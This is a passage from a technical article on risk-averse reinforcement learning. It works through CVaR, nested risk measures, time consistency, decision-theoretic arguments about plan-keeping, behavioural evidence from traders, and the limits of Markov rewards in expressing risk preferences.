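The first term is the entropic risk measure, and the second does not depend on the policy. Optimising EVaR therefore means solving an exponential-utility problem for each λ and keeping the best result, which requires no memory if there is no discounting. In the two-step example, for every λ, either always playing safe or always gambling is optimal, so an EVaR agent does not benefit from remembering the draw at any level. A designer who wants to protect against bad outcomes but cannot give the policy a memory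 could therefore choose EVaR, although this would rule out the policy that is best for CVaR.

### How much the tracking costs

The remaining target can take many values. If the reward at each of 100 steps is a whole number from 0 to 10, the running return has at most 1,001 possible values, which is manageable. But if the rewards are arbitrary decimals, almost every reward sequence may have a different sum, and the table could become as large as the set of histories it was meant to replace.

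Rounding the remaining target limits the size of the table, and the resulting error can be bounded. Bäuerle and Ott prove that changing the target by some amount changes the smallest expected shortfall by at most that amount. So if the target is rounded to the nearest 0.1 at each of 100 steps, the computed expected shortfall is off by at most 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the computed CVaR by at most 5/α. Rounding errors in opposite directions will often cancel, making the actual error smaller, but the CVaR bound grows as α shrinks, so low levels need finer grids.

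Variance is harder to handle. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that maximising the mean return subject to a limit on its variance is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others, so no algorithm is likely to solve all large instances quickly. To see why, suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent receives 100 and stops, or goes through a list of amounts and accepts or refuses each one. To achieve zero variance, it must find amounts on the list that add up to exactly 100, which is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms that are practical when rewards are small whole numbers, because their running time depends on the size of the rewards.

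### Carrying a risk level instead

The running return has no natural upper limit in a long episode, and its scale differs from one problem to the next. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed to track a changing risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Many later papers adopted the method. It starts from a second formula for CVaR,

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of E[ξX], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

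We can picture an opponent who reweights the episodes to make the average return as low as possible, but who cannot multiply any episode's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.5, the opponent can at most double each probability, so it lowers the average most by putting all the weight on the worst half.

The opponent can also proceed in stages. Let p_i be the probability that the first chance event turns out as i, and let ζ_i be its probability after reweighting. For a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level,

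CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ over i of ζ_i × CVaR_{αζ_i/p_i}(X given i).

The level therefore changes from α to αζ_i/p_i. In the two-step example at α = 0.5, each draw has probability 0.5, so the new level is ζ_i. If the policy gambles only after a 0 and the opponent puts weight 0.9 on that draw, the CVaR of the gamble at level 0.9 is (0.4 × 10)/0.9, or 4.44. After the 6, the return is 10 for certain. The weighted average is 0.9 × 4.44 + 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is the correct CVaR.

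Chow and colleagues look for a good policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level, then minimising over ζ. This gives the right answer in the two-step example. After a 0, the level is 0.9 and the gamble's 4.44 beats the safe 4, so the agent gambles. After the good draw, the level is 0.1 and the gamble is worth 0, so the agent takes the safe 4. The changing level also describes the agent's behaviour well, since the agent is almost risk-neutral after the bad draw and very cautious after the good one.

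But the method does not always work. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. Half of all episodes start in a state where the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The other half pay 10, whatever the agent does. The risk level is 0.5.

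If the agent always takes the certain 0, the worst half of episodes return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it always gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Randomising between the two does not improve on 0, so 0 is the best attainable CVaR.

Let ζ be the weight the opponent puts on the state with the choice. The next table gives the weighted value of each action at three values of ζ.

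| ζ | Certain 0 | Gamble | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each action is its lowest value over all ζ, which is 0 for the certain payment and −14 for the gamble. The risk-level recursion first picks the better action at each ζ and then takes the minimum over ζ, which gives 4, a CVaR that no policy has. The recursion in effect lets the agent see the opponent's weights before it acts, but a real agent has to act first. A finer grid of risk levels does not help, because the recursion would still take the maximum before the minimum. The two actions are also tied at ζ = 0.6, so an arbitrary tie-break decides whether the agent gets a CVaR of 0 or −14.

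The remaining-target method avoids the problem because it swaps two maxima rather than a maximum and a minimum. A risk-level recursion does work for value at risk, the α-quantile of the return, for the same reason. Hau and colleagues show that the decomposition of value at risk uses a maximum over ζ.

They suspect that researchers overlooked the error for years because the recursion evaluates a fixed policy correctly and fails only when it is used to choose one. Among the affected work, they list a method for planning the motion of automated vehicles and the algorithm of Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes for agents that do not know the transition probabilities. They also found that a similar recursion for EVaR, proposed by Ni and Lai in 2022, can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy.

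Godbout and Durand explain the error in more detail. Suppose that in the counterexample above the agent takes the certain 0 at risk levels up to 0.6 and gambles at higher levels. The recursion assigns the agent level 0.6, so the agent takes the 0, and its true CVaR is 0. To obtain 0, the opponent would have to put all the weight on episodes that reach the choice, which corresponds to level 1. But at level 1 this policy gambles, with a mean of 40. The opponent cannot apply the worst weights without changing the agent's action, so the recursion overstates the CVaR by 4.

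Godbout and Durand prove that the recursive value is never below the policy's true CVaR. The two are equal exactly when some worst-case weighting is consistent with the actions the policy takes at the resulting risk levels. This always holds for Markov policies, whose actions do not depend on the risk level. An engineer should therefore treat the method's output as an optimistic estimate and simulate the resulting policy to measure its actual performance.

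Godbout and Durand show that there may be no single policy on states and risk levels that is optimal for every starting level, although the promise of one was another attraction of the method. In their three-action example, adapted from Hau and colleagues, the best action depends on the starting level and changes at 0.375 and 0.6875. Agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and current level therefore cannot be optimal for all three.

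Godbout and Durand conclude that one should train a separate policy for each starting level, as they say the remaining-target method already does. A full table of remaining targets is better because its entries do not depend on α, so agents with different starting levels can share it and differ only in their first target. The risk-level method still has one practical advantage, since the same grid from 0 to 1 fits every problem.

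### What return distributions add

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of the return from each state and action instead of only its mean. Any risk measure can be computed from that distribution, but the agent may still need to know how much reward it has already collected. In the two-step example, the agent chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10 after either draw. Even if it knows these distributions exactly, it cannot tell which action is better without knowing what it received from the first draw.

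Some distributional algorithms apply a fixed risk measure to the future return at every state. With CVaR at 0.5, the gamble is worth 0 and the safe option is worth 4, so the agent always chooses the safe option and gets a CVaR of 4 instead of 5. Moghimi and Ku note that such algorithms in general optimise neither a static measure nor a nested one. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* gives a more general limit for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. Backward induction on the original state can optimise only the mean and exponential utilities exactly, even when it uses full return distributions.

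Return distributions are more useful when the state also contains the running return. Moghimi and Ku's algorithm for spectral measures alternates between learning a policy and updating a function h. With h fixed, it learns the policy that maximises the expected value of h, along with the return distribution. It then uses the quantiles of the return distribution at the start of the episode to update h directly, which replaces the computationally intensive global search. They report that it outperforms both risk-neutral and earlier risk-averse distributional methods in their experiments.

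Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy. In the two-step example with CVaR at 0.5, suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that always plays safe. Half of that policy's returns are 4 and half are 10. Under Moghimi and Ku's definition, the 0.5-quantile is the lower value, so the new target is 4. With that target, the agent again plays safe after a 0, and the CVaR stays at 4. Starting from the policy that always gambles gives a target of 6 and then the same result. For CVaR alone, one can avoid this by trying many starting targets, which is practical because the search is over one number.

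### Markov policies in practice

Many practitioners leave out the running return and look for a good Markov policy. They usually use a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters step by step to raise its estimated CVaR. As Luo and Delage (2026) describe in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, the algorithm samples a batch of episodes, keeps the fraction α with the lowest returns, and makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return falls below the α-quantile.

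This wastes most of the data. At α = 0.05, only 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 affect the policy. The agent learns nothing from successful episodes, a problem that Luo and Delage, following earlier work, call "blindness to success". If all the returns in the tail are equal, the gradient is zero. This happens in the two-step example when the agent always plays safe, because every episode in the worst half returns 4.

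One remedy caps the return at its α-quantile and rewards the agent at every step with the increase in the capped running return. Luo and Delage attribute this idea to Mead and colleagues (2025). In the two-step example with a cap of 10, playing safe after a 0 gives a reward of 4, while gambling gives 5 on average. After a 6, playing safe still gives 4, but gambling gives only 2 on average because any return above 10 adds no reward. An agent that sees its running return would learn the optimal policy from these rewards. But a Markov agent can respond only to the average over both draws, which is 4 for playing safe and 3.5 for gambling, so it always plays safe and reaches a CVaR of 4.

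Luo and Delage's own remedy uses the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of all quantiles below α. They write the objective as a weighted sum of the CVaR and this average. The two terms are equal, so the objective is unchanged, but they give different training signals. Since quantiles have a valid recursion, the policy can learn from every episode through the second term. They report that, in test problems where one can check whether the agent avoids risk, this substantially improves on the ordinary CVaR policy gradient and consistently outperforms other existing methods. These comparisons concern Markov policies, so they don't measure how much a policy with memory would gain.

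Luo and Delage give two reasons for accepting the restriction to Markov policies. First, these policies are simpler, and earlier studies found that they perform well in practice. Second, the optimal quantile policy depends on two learned functions and has to compare the rewards collected so far with the learned quantiles to decide which risk level to act on. They expect this to be hard to learn reliably with neural networks.

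According to Luo and Delage, Lim and Malik (2022) showed that if some Markov policy is optimal for CVaR, one can recover the optimal history-dependent policy from that policy's quantiles. This condition holds only in special cases. It fails in the two-step example at α = 0.5, where the best Markov policy loses a fifth of the attainable CVaR. It is hard to know in advance how much would be lost in a larger problem. A direct test is to add the running return to the policy's inputs, retrain it, and compare the CVaR of the two policies on fresh episodes. A clear gain would show that leaving out the running return had reduced CVaR, but the absence of a gain could also mean that training failed to use the extra input.

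## Keeping the original plan or judging risk afresh at each step

In the two-step example, the plan with the highest CVaR at level 0.5 is to gamble after a draw of 0 and play safe after a draw of 6. Suppose the agent draws 0, so it has nothing yet and must choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If it recomputes CVaR at level 0.5 using only the outcomes still possible, the safe option is worth 4 and the gamble is worth 0. It would then play safe and abandon the original plan, even though neither the risk measure nor its level has changed.

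An agent that switches to the safe 4 ends up playing safe after either draw. At the start, that policy had a CVaR of 4, compared with 5 for the original plan. The conflict also arises at other levels. Adding a sure amount to a return adds the same amount to its CVaR, so an agent that recomputes CVaR after the draw acts the same way after a 0 as after a 6. But the best plan treats the two draws differently at every level between 5/12 and 11/12. In this range, the agent declines the gamble it had planned to take after a 0 if the level is below 5/6. If the level is above 5/6, it gambles after a 6, when it had planned to play safe.

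### Time consistency and three kinds of agent

Time consistency requires the agent's original plan to remain its best plan at every later step, and researchers usually express this as a condition on values. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, compare two plans that give the same immediate reward. If one is at least as good as the other in every situation that can follow, it must be at least as good today. Static CVaR fails this test. After a 0, always playing safe is worth 4 and the original plan is worth 0. After a 6, both are worth 10. Always playing safe is therefore at least as good whatever the draw, yet it has the lower CVaR before the draw.

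Strotz described the possible responses to such a conflict in a 1955 paper on people whose spending plans change over time. A person can commit to the original plan, revise it without having foreseen the revision, or choose a plan that takes their later revisions into account. To see how these differ, suppose someone offers the agent a sure 4.5 before the first draw to stay out.

| Agent | Response to the sure 4.5 | Choice after a draw of 0 | CVaR seen from the start |
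| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its plan | Declines | Gambles | 5 |
| Revises naively | Declines | Plays safe | 4 |
| Plans around its revisions | Accepts | None to make | 4.5 |

The naive agent does worst because it turns down 4.5, expecting to follow a plan worth 5, and then follows one worth 4. The agent that foresees that it will revise its plan accepts the 4.5. Without that offer, it would pay up to 1 for a device that forced it to gamble after a 0.

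### Should past risks matter?

One might think that the agent should simply take the 4, because the draw is over and the episodes with a 6 can no longer happen. Decision theorists have developed this thought into an argument against CVaR and many other objectives. Hammond gave a well-known version in 1988. In outline, it rests on three premises:

- Reduction: the agent ranks plans by the probability distribution of the final return, however many stages it takes to produce it.
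- Consistency: the agent carries out the plan that it ranked highest at the start.
- Separability: the agent's preference at any choice depends only on the final returns that are still possible. What would have happened if chance had gone the other way is irrelevant. (Hammond and Machina discuss this premise under the name "consequentialism".)

For any three lotteries A, B and C, suppose the agent gets to choose between A and B with probability p and otherwise receives C. By separability, its preference between A and B is the same as if C had never been possible. By consistency, the plan it ranks highest at the start must include the choice it would make between A and B. By reduction, ranking the two plans means ranking two mixtures, where one gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and the other replaces A with B. The agent must therefore prefer the mixture with A exactly when it prefers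 A to B. This is the independence axiom, the central assumption behind expected utility.

The two-step example shows how CVaR violates the independence axiom. Let A be the gamble on 0 or 10, B the safe 4, and C a certain 10, the agent's total if it draws a 6 and plays safe. On their own, A has a CVaR of 0 and B has a CVaR of 4, so B ranks higher. When each is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with A has a CVaR of 5 and the mixture with B has a CVaR of 4, so the ranking reverses.

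An agent that starts out ranking plans by static CVaR must therefore give up at least one premise. The naive agent and the agent that foresees that it will revise its plan both give up consistency, because neither carries out the plan with the highest CVaR. The agent that keeps its original plan gives up separability.

Machina defended this last option in 1989. According to *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), he agreed that dynamic inconsistency is undesirable, but proposed to avoid it by letting what came before affect later choices. He argued that separability, which requires an agent to ignore branches that chance has ruled out, assumes the point in dispute. An agent that violates independence cares about how the outcomes of different branches combine, so if it has to ignore those branches, it is no longer acting on its own preferences. In Machina's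 example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than favour either child. The child who loses the toss points out that the mother still prefers a coin toss to handing over the treat, and asks for another. The mother can reasonably refuse, because that child has already had a fair chance.

McClennen's theory of resolute choice also has the agent keep its plan, but for a different reason. According to Heimer and colleagues, a resolute agent sticks to its plan even though it would choose differently if someone offered it the same options afresh. Machina's agent doesn't prefer to depart from its plan, because its later preferences already take account of the risks it has run.

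How convincing Machina's reply is depends on why someone wanted a high CVaR. If a company runs 1,000 copies of the agent, about 500 of them draw a 6 and finish with 10. Those episodes really happen, and if the other 500 copies gamble, the average over the worst half of all episodes rises from 4 to about 5. With a single episode, the draw of 6 is only something that might have happened, so it is much harder to explain to someone who holds nothing why it should count in favour of a gamble.

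Separability allows an agent to take its past winnings into account. An agent with square-root utility plans to gamble after a 6 and play safe after a 0. It still wants to follow this plan after the draw, as long as it counts the 6 as part of its final return. It would change its mind only if it applied the square root to the second payment alone, for which the gamble has a certainty equivalent of 2.5. An agent that values its total return needs to know its running return, but it has no reason to consider the outcome that did not occur.

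### Nested risk measures

Changing how the agent values risk can also restore time consistency. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that several common definitions of time consistency are equivalent. One of them requires that if two returns will have the same value tomorrow whatever happens until then, they also have the same value today.

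This determines the form of the measure. Let X be a return and V its value tomorrow, which is uncertain today but known by tomorrow. A known amount is worth itself, so X and V have the same value tomorrow and must therefore have the same value today:

ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(X)).

Applying this repeatedly turns the measure into a chain of one-step risk measures, each applied to the output of the next. Cheridito and Kupper (2010) state the result in general form in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*. Ruszczyński and Zhang credit the version for a sequence of costs over time to Ruszczyński (2010).

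In a decision process, the nested risk measure gives the recursion

V_t(s) = max over a of ρ(r + V_{t+1}(s′)),

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and V is 0 once the episode is over. If ρ is the ordinary mean, this is the usual Bellman equation. If ρ is CVaR at 0.5, the second step of the two-step example is worth 4 after either draw, because the safe 4 beats the gamble's 0. At the first step, the agent faces an even chance of 4 or 10, which has a CVaR of 4. It always plays safe, and it never wants to change its mind.

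Ruszczyński and Zhang note that some Markov policy is optimal for such an objective. The proof works backwards from the last step. There, as with the expected return, reward already collected adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the best action depends only on the state. The one-step measure is monotone, meaning that raising the value of any next state never lowers the current value. So one step earlier, the agent loses nothing by planning to take the best action in each next state, whatever it did before. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

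This works only if the one-step risk measure does not depend on the history and the rewards add up over steps. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) studies trajectory rewards, which give a single score to a complete episode. With these rewards, even the nested objective requires a history-dependent policy.

### The price over many steps

Nested measures can be extremely cautious in long episodes. Suppose the agent tosses ten independent coins, each of which pays 0 or 10. The mean return is 50. The static CVaR at 0.5, which is the average return in the worst half of episodes, is about 37.7. The nested CVaR at 0.5 is 0. It is calculated backward from the last toss, which has a CVaR of 0. The last toss therefore adds nothing to the value of the ninth, which is also 0, and the same is true at each step back to the first.

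An agent using this nested measure would choose a sure 1 over the ten tosses, although the tosses return less than 1 only once in 1,024 episodes. The agent that plans around its own revisions would choose the tosses, because it has no decisions left to make once they begin and can rely on their static value of 37.7. The two agents therefore choose differently here, although they behave alike in the two-step example.

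The opponent who reweights episodes helps explain the gap. Under static CVaR at 0.5, the opponent can at most double the probability of any complete episode, while under the nested version it can double the probability of a bad result at every toss. Over ten tosses, this multiplies the probability of getting ten zeros by 1,024, which is enough to make that sequence certain.

| Tosses | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.5 | Nested CVaR at 0.5 | Entropic risk measure, λ = 0.1 |
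| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 50 | 37.7 | 0 | 38.0 |
| 100 | 500 | 460 | 0 | 380 |

A designer could choose a milder level for each step. With a level of about 0.80, ten tosses have a nested value of 37.7, the same as the static CVaR at 0.5. But a hundred tosses then have a nested value of 377, while the static CVaR is 460, so the designer would need a different level for each episode length. Good and bad tosses partly cancel over a long episode, and the static measure reflects this, whereas the nested measure deducts fully for risk at every toss. The entropic measure does too, so its last entry is ten times the one above it.

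Ruszczyński and Zhang use a different one-step measure, partly because it is easier to estimate from samples. In terms of rewards, it is the expected value of the worst of N independent draws of the next outcome. With N = 2, a single toss is worth 2.5 and ten tosses are worth 25. They also bound their learning algorithm's regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one during training. The bound contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps, which is 512 for N = 2 and ten steps. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as episodes get longer, though the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

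### When the timing of news changes the value

A risk measure is law-invariant if it assigns the same value to any two returns with the same probability distribution. All the static measures discussed so far have this property, but nested CVaR does not. Suppose the agent has to gamble after either draw in the two-step example. Its return is then 0, 6, 10 or 16 with equal probability. If it learns the result of the first draw before the second, the nested CVaR at 0.5 is 0. If a single announcement reveals the total, there is only one step and the value is the ordinary CVaR of 3. An agent with this objective would give up as much as 3 units of return to hear both results together, even though it has no decision to make in between.

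Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that only the entropic family is both time consistent and law invariant under three basic assumptions: adding a sure amount adds that amount to the value, a return that is never lower than another does not have a lower value, and any possible loss, however unlikely, lowers the value. The family includes the expected return as λ approaches 0, the worst case as λ grows without limit, and risk-seeking members with negative λ.

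Their proof builds every lottery out of small bets. Each bet wins or loses a small amount ε with equal probability, plus a payment that makes the agent indifferent to accepting it. Because its values are time-consistent, the agent is also indifferent to a series of such bets under any stopping rule that sets a latest stopping time. For some λ, an agent with exponential utility would be indifferent to the same bet. Stopping the series when the total is close to one of two chosen amounts produces a lottery on those amounts, which both agents value at the starting total. Repeating this construction along a tree approximates any bounded lottery, and the approximation improves as ε shrinks. The two agents therefore agree on every lottery.

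The proof uses the assumption about sure amounts to keep the payment for a small bet the same at every level of wealth. Without that assumption, and with slightly stronger versions of the other basic properties, Kupper and Schachermayer obtain a much larger class: all certainty equivalents u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) with a continuous, strictly increasing u. This class includes square-root utility but still excludes CVaR. In *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern for a class of risk measures in continuous time. With the assumption, only the entropic family remains, while without it they obtain certainty equivalents whose utility function may change over time.

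The problem can arise even in short episodes. Kupper and Schachermayer worked with infinitely many steps, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove the theorem for just two, assuming that fresh randomness arrives at each step and can produce any bounded lottery. A particular environment may be too simple to produce a conflict. In the two-step example at level 0.4, the agent plans to play safe after either draw and still prefers to do so once the draw has happened.

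Kupper and Schachermayer also build separability into their definition of time consistency, meaning that the value in a given situation may depend only on what the return can be in that situation. Machina rejects this assumption, so their theorem doesn't refute his position. They themselves write that violating independence leads to inconsistency "at least if the preferences are not updated in an adequate way".

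Beiglböck and colleagues question law invariance instead. They argue that when information arrives over time, a risk measure may reasonably depend on when uncertainty is resolved as well as on the return's final distribution. Their weaker condition, adapted law invariance, requires two returns to have equal values only if they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way. Under mild technical conditions, the time-consistent measures that satisfy it are exactly the nested ones whose one-step measures are law-invariant. These include nested CVaR. The argument is a good defence of nested measures if early news is useful or waiting is unpleasant. It is weaker for an agent that cares only about its final total and cannot act on the news, as in the example where the value changes from 3 to 0.

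### Reading the original plan as a changing risk measure

Moghimi and Ku interpret an agent that keeps its plan as choosing a risk preference at the start that then changes as new information arrives. They find the policy by other means and use the decomposition of CVaR into changing risk levels only to explain it. The decomposition can fail when used to find a policy.

In the two-step example, other levels fit the plan besides 0.9 after a 0 and 0.1 after a 6. After a 0, any level from 5/6 to 1 makes the gamble at least as good as the safe 4, and the decomposition gives the correct total of 5 if the level after a 6 is 1 minus that number. The agent's behaviour therefore does not determine a single risk preference at the second step.

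Moghimi and Ku extend the method to spectral measures, where both the risk levels and their weights change with earlier outcomes. If the objective is half the CVaR at level 0.5 plus half the mean, the best plan stays the same. After a 0, that plan fits an agent that puts about 62% of the weight on CVaR at level 0.8 and the rest on the mean. After a 6, it fits one that puts about 29% on CVaR at level 0.2 and the rest on the mean. By these measures, the gamble is worth about 4.2 after a 0 and about 3.6 after a 6, so it beats the safe 4 only after a 0.

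This shows that a person can defend each step of the plan by pointing to a risk measure that supports it. However, the measure used after a 0 depends on what would have happened after a 6. Suppose the other half of episodes ended with a certain 3 instead of 10. Playing safe after a 0 would then give a CVaR of 3 at level 0.5, while gambling would give 1.5, so the best plan would be to play safe. The agent would have the same amount and the same two options as before, but it should now choose differently. Moghimi and Ku's reading makes plan-keeping easier to understand, but it doesn't satisfy someone who accepts separability.

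### What people do after gains and losses

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden tested principles like these on people in 1998, using a well-known pattern of choices that violates independence. Heimer and colleagues report that the experiment found a violation of only one of four principles, timing independence, which requires people to choose the same way before and after a chance event. This suggests that people give up consistency more readily than separability or reduction. But the participants made their choices before learning the outcomes of the earlier gambles, so the experiment cannot show how they respond to winning or losing.

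In one of the first experiments on that response, Thaler and Johnson (1990) found that people took more risk after a loss, but only if the gamble offered a chance to win back what they had lost. This "break-even effect" resembles the behaviour of the CVaR agent, which gambles after a 0 because the safe 4 cannot bring it to its target of 10. The resemblance is limited because the CVaR agent planned its gamble before the draw. Thaler and Johnson also described a "house money" effect, in which people gamble more freely with money they have just received.

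Later studies disagreed about whether losses make people bolder or more careful. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, used new and existing data to argue that it depends on whether the loss has been settled. People avoided risk after a realised loss but took more risk after a paper loss of the same size. In his explanation, as Heimer and colleagues describe it, people consider a paper loss together with the next gamble, while a realised loss resets the point from which they measure gains and losses. If he is right, predicting what someone will do next requires knowing which losses they regard as closed, as well as their running return.

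The pattern also depends on the type of gamble. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, used gambles with negative skew, such as a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. With these gambles, people took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the outcomes were realised. Heimer and colleagues report that Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber also found no loss-chasing with such gambles.

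Heimer and colleagues compared what people plan with what they go on to do. They first examined 187,521 traders at an online brokerage, mostly betting on currencies. When opening a position, every trader had to set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically. Traders could change these limits later or close the position themselves. Of these traders, 46% most often set a smaller limit for the loss than for the gain, 32% most often did the reverse, and 22% most often kept the two equal, which was the brokerage's default.

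The traders then did the opposite of what most had planned. They most often responded to losses by moving the loss limit further away, and to gains by closing the position early. With borrowed money taken into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than its gain limit. The traders might have been responding to news, although half of the positions lasted less than 3.6 hours.

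The laboratory experiment removed that possibility. In it, 295 people could bet 50 cents, with equal chances of doubling the money or losing it. One group could bet only once. A second could bet for up to 26 rounds and stop at any time. A third had the same 26 rounds, but first had to set binding limits on their total gain and loss. Of those in the third group who started betting, 84.0% chose a tighter limit on losses than on gains, and the average gain limit was more than three times the average loss limit. People in the second group were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it.

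Some participants seemed to expect this. The share who started betting was 13 percentage points higher with binding limits than without them, which suggests people valued being held to their plans. In another version with non-binding limits, people started just as often as with binding ones, but most then broke their plans, so they seem to have overestimated their own discipline.

These results do not show how people with static CVaR preferences behave. Every bet was fair, so no stopping rule could change the average gain from zero, and an agent that maximises CVaR at any level below 1, or has a strictly concave utility, would never have started. The participants also departed from their plans in the opposite direction to the CVaR agent in the two-step example at level 0.5. That agent plans to gamble after the bad draw and is then tempted to play safe, whereas the participants planned to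 stop after losses and then carried on. Heimer and colleagues find that prospect theory fits their data best. In that theory, people measure outcomes from a reference point, respond less to each further unit of gain or loss, and give too much weight to small probabilities. A plan to stop early after losses and continue after gains is attractive at the start because it creates a small chance of a large win.

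A learner that tries to serve such a person must decide which of the two preferences to treat as the person's own. Heimer and colleagues favour the plan. They presented the same choices differently in a separate study and concluded that the results supported using the plan as the standard of welfare. In their simulations, departing from the plan was costly over a wide range of assumptions. The demand for binding limits also supports following the plan, at least for the people who wanted them.

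But Heimer and colleagues acknowledge that psychological biases may affect both the plan and the later choice. If people start betting because they overrate a small chance of a large win, holding them to the plan protects them from chasing losses but also preserves the mistake that led them to bet. Someone without that bias might not have started betting, and a learner could not infer this from the limits people set or the bets they then made.

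## Which risk-averse preferences a reward function can express

A learner that knows which preferences to serve must still state them in a form an agent can optimise. In reinforcement learning this is usually a Markov reward, whose expected sum the agent maximises. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that such a reward is enough for any goal or purpose. Risk aversion is a standard challenge to this hypothesis, and whether the challenge succeeds depends on the kind of risk aversion and on what it means for a reward to "express" a preference.

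### Making a policy optimal and ranking all policies

Skalse and Abate distinguish a weak and a strong sense in which a reward function can express a task. In the weak sense, the desired policy only has to be optimal under the reward. In the strong sense, the reward must rank all policies correctly from best to worst.

The weak sense is easy to satisfy if the wanted policy is deterministic and depends only on the state. The designer can give a reward of 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any Markov reward, the optimal stationary policies are exactly those that keep to some list of allowed actions for each state. A Markov reward therefore can't single out "always go in the same direction", because if left and right are both allowed everywhere, an agent that switches between them is also optimal.

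The policy with the highest CVaR in the two-step example has a similar problem. It gambles after a draw of 0 and plays safe after a draw of 6, but a Markov reward must reward each action the same way after either draw. Let x be the average reward for playing safe and y the average reward for gambling. If we ignore the first step, which the agent cannot influence, always playing safe earns x, always gambling earns y, and the CVaR-optimal policy earns (x + y)/2. This is less than the larger of x and y unless they are equal, so the policy maximizes expected reward only if x = y. All four policies then have the same expected reward, so the reward function does not favor the one with the highest CVaR.

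A Markov reward can express fewer preferences in the strong sense. Both of the policies that respond to the draw earn (x + y)/2, so every Markov reward ranks them equally. Exponential utility with λ = 0.1 ranks them differently, with a certainty equivalent of 6.48 if the agent gambles only after a 6 and 6.43 if it gambles only after a 0. The best policy under this utility is to always play safe, and a reward of 1 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble makes that policy optimal. So an objective can have an optimal policy that needs no memory and still rank policies in a way that no Markov reward reproduces.

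Skalse and Abate prefer the strong meaning because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that a reward can satisfy the weaker meaning without satisfying the strong one. For preferences that satisfy a set of axioms of rational planning, and for any fixed discount factor below 1, some Markov reward makes the best policy optimal and gives it the correct value, but may misrank the others. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward that gets the best policy right assigns −30 and −20 to two paths, although the original preferences favour the path assigned −30. The construction also has limited practical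 use, because the designer must already know the value of the best policy to compute the reward.

### Why a Markov reward cannot bend the return

A designer who wants square-root utility might look for a new reward whose return is the square root of the old one. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists under fairly broad conditions. Let R₁ and R₂ be two rewards on the same states and actions, with the same discount factor γ of at least 0.5. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns they give to an endless sequence of state–action pairs. Suppose that for any two conceivable sequences ξ and ξ′,

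G₁(ξ) ≤ G₁(ξ′) exactly when G₂(ξ) ≤ G₂(ξ′).

If two Markov rewards agree on which sequences are better, then their returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy G₁(ξ) = a + bG₂(ξ) for every sequence ξ, where a and b are constants and b > 0. Shifting and rescaling the return this way does not change how an agent ranks gambles, so the two rewards also agree on every gamble between sequences.

One can see why by looking at ties. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and that three state–action pairs pay 0, 4 and 10. Collecting 4 at every step gives a return of 8. Collecting 10 at steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on, and 0 at the others, also gives 8, because those steps carry 40% of the total discounted weight. The new reward has to preserve this tie, so its middle value must also lie 40% of the way from its lowest value to its highest. The same argument works for any three rewards, and this fixes the whole of R₂ except for its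 scale and starting point. (Skalse and Abate give a geometric version of the argument, in which these mixed sequences fill the edges of a simplex.)

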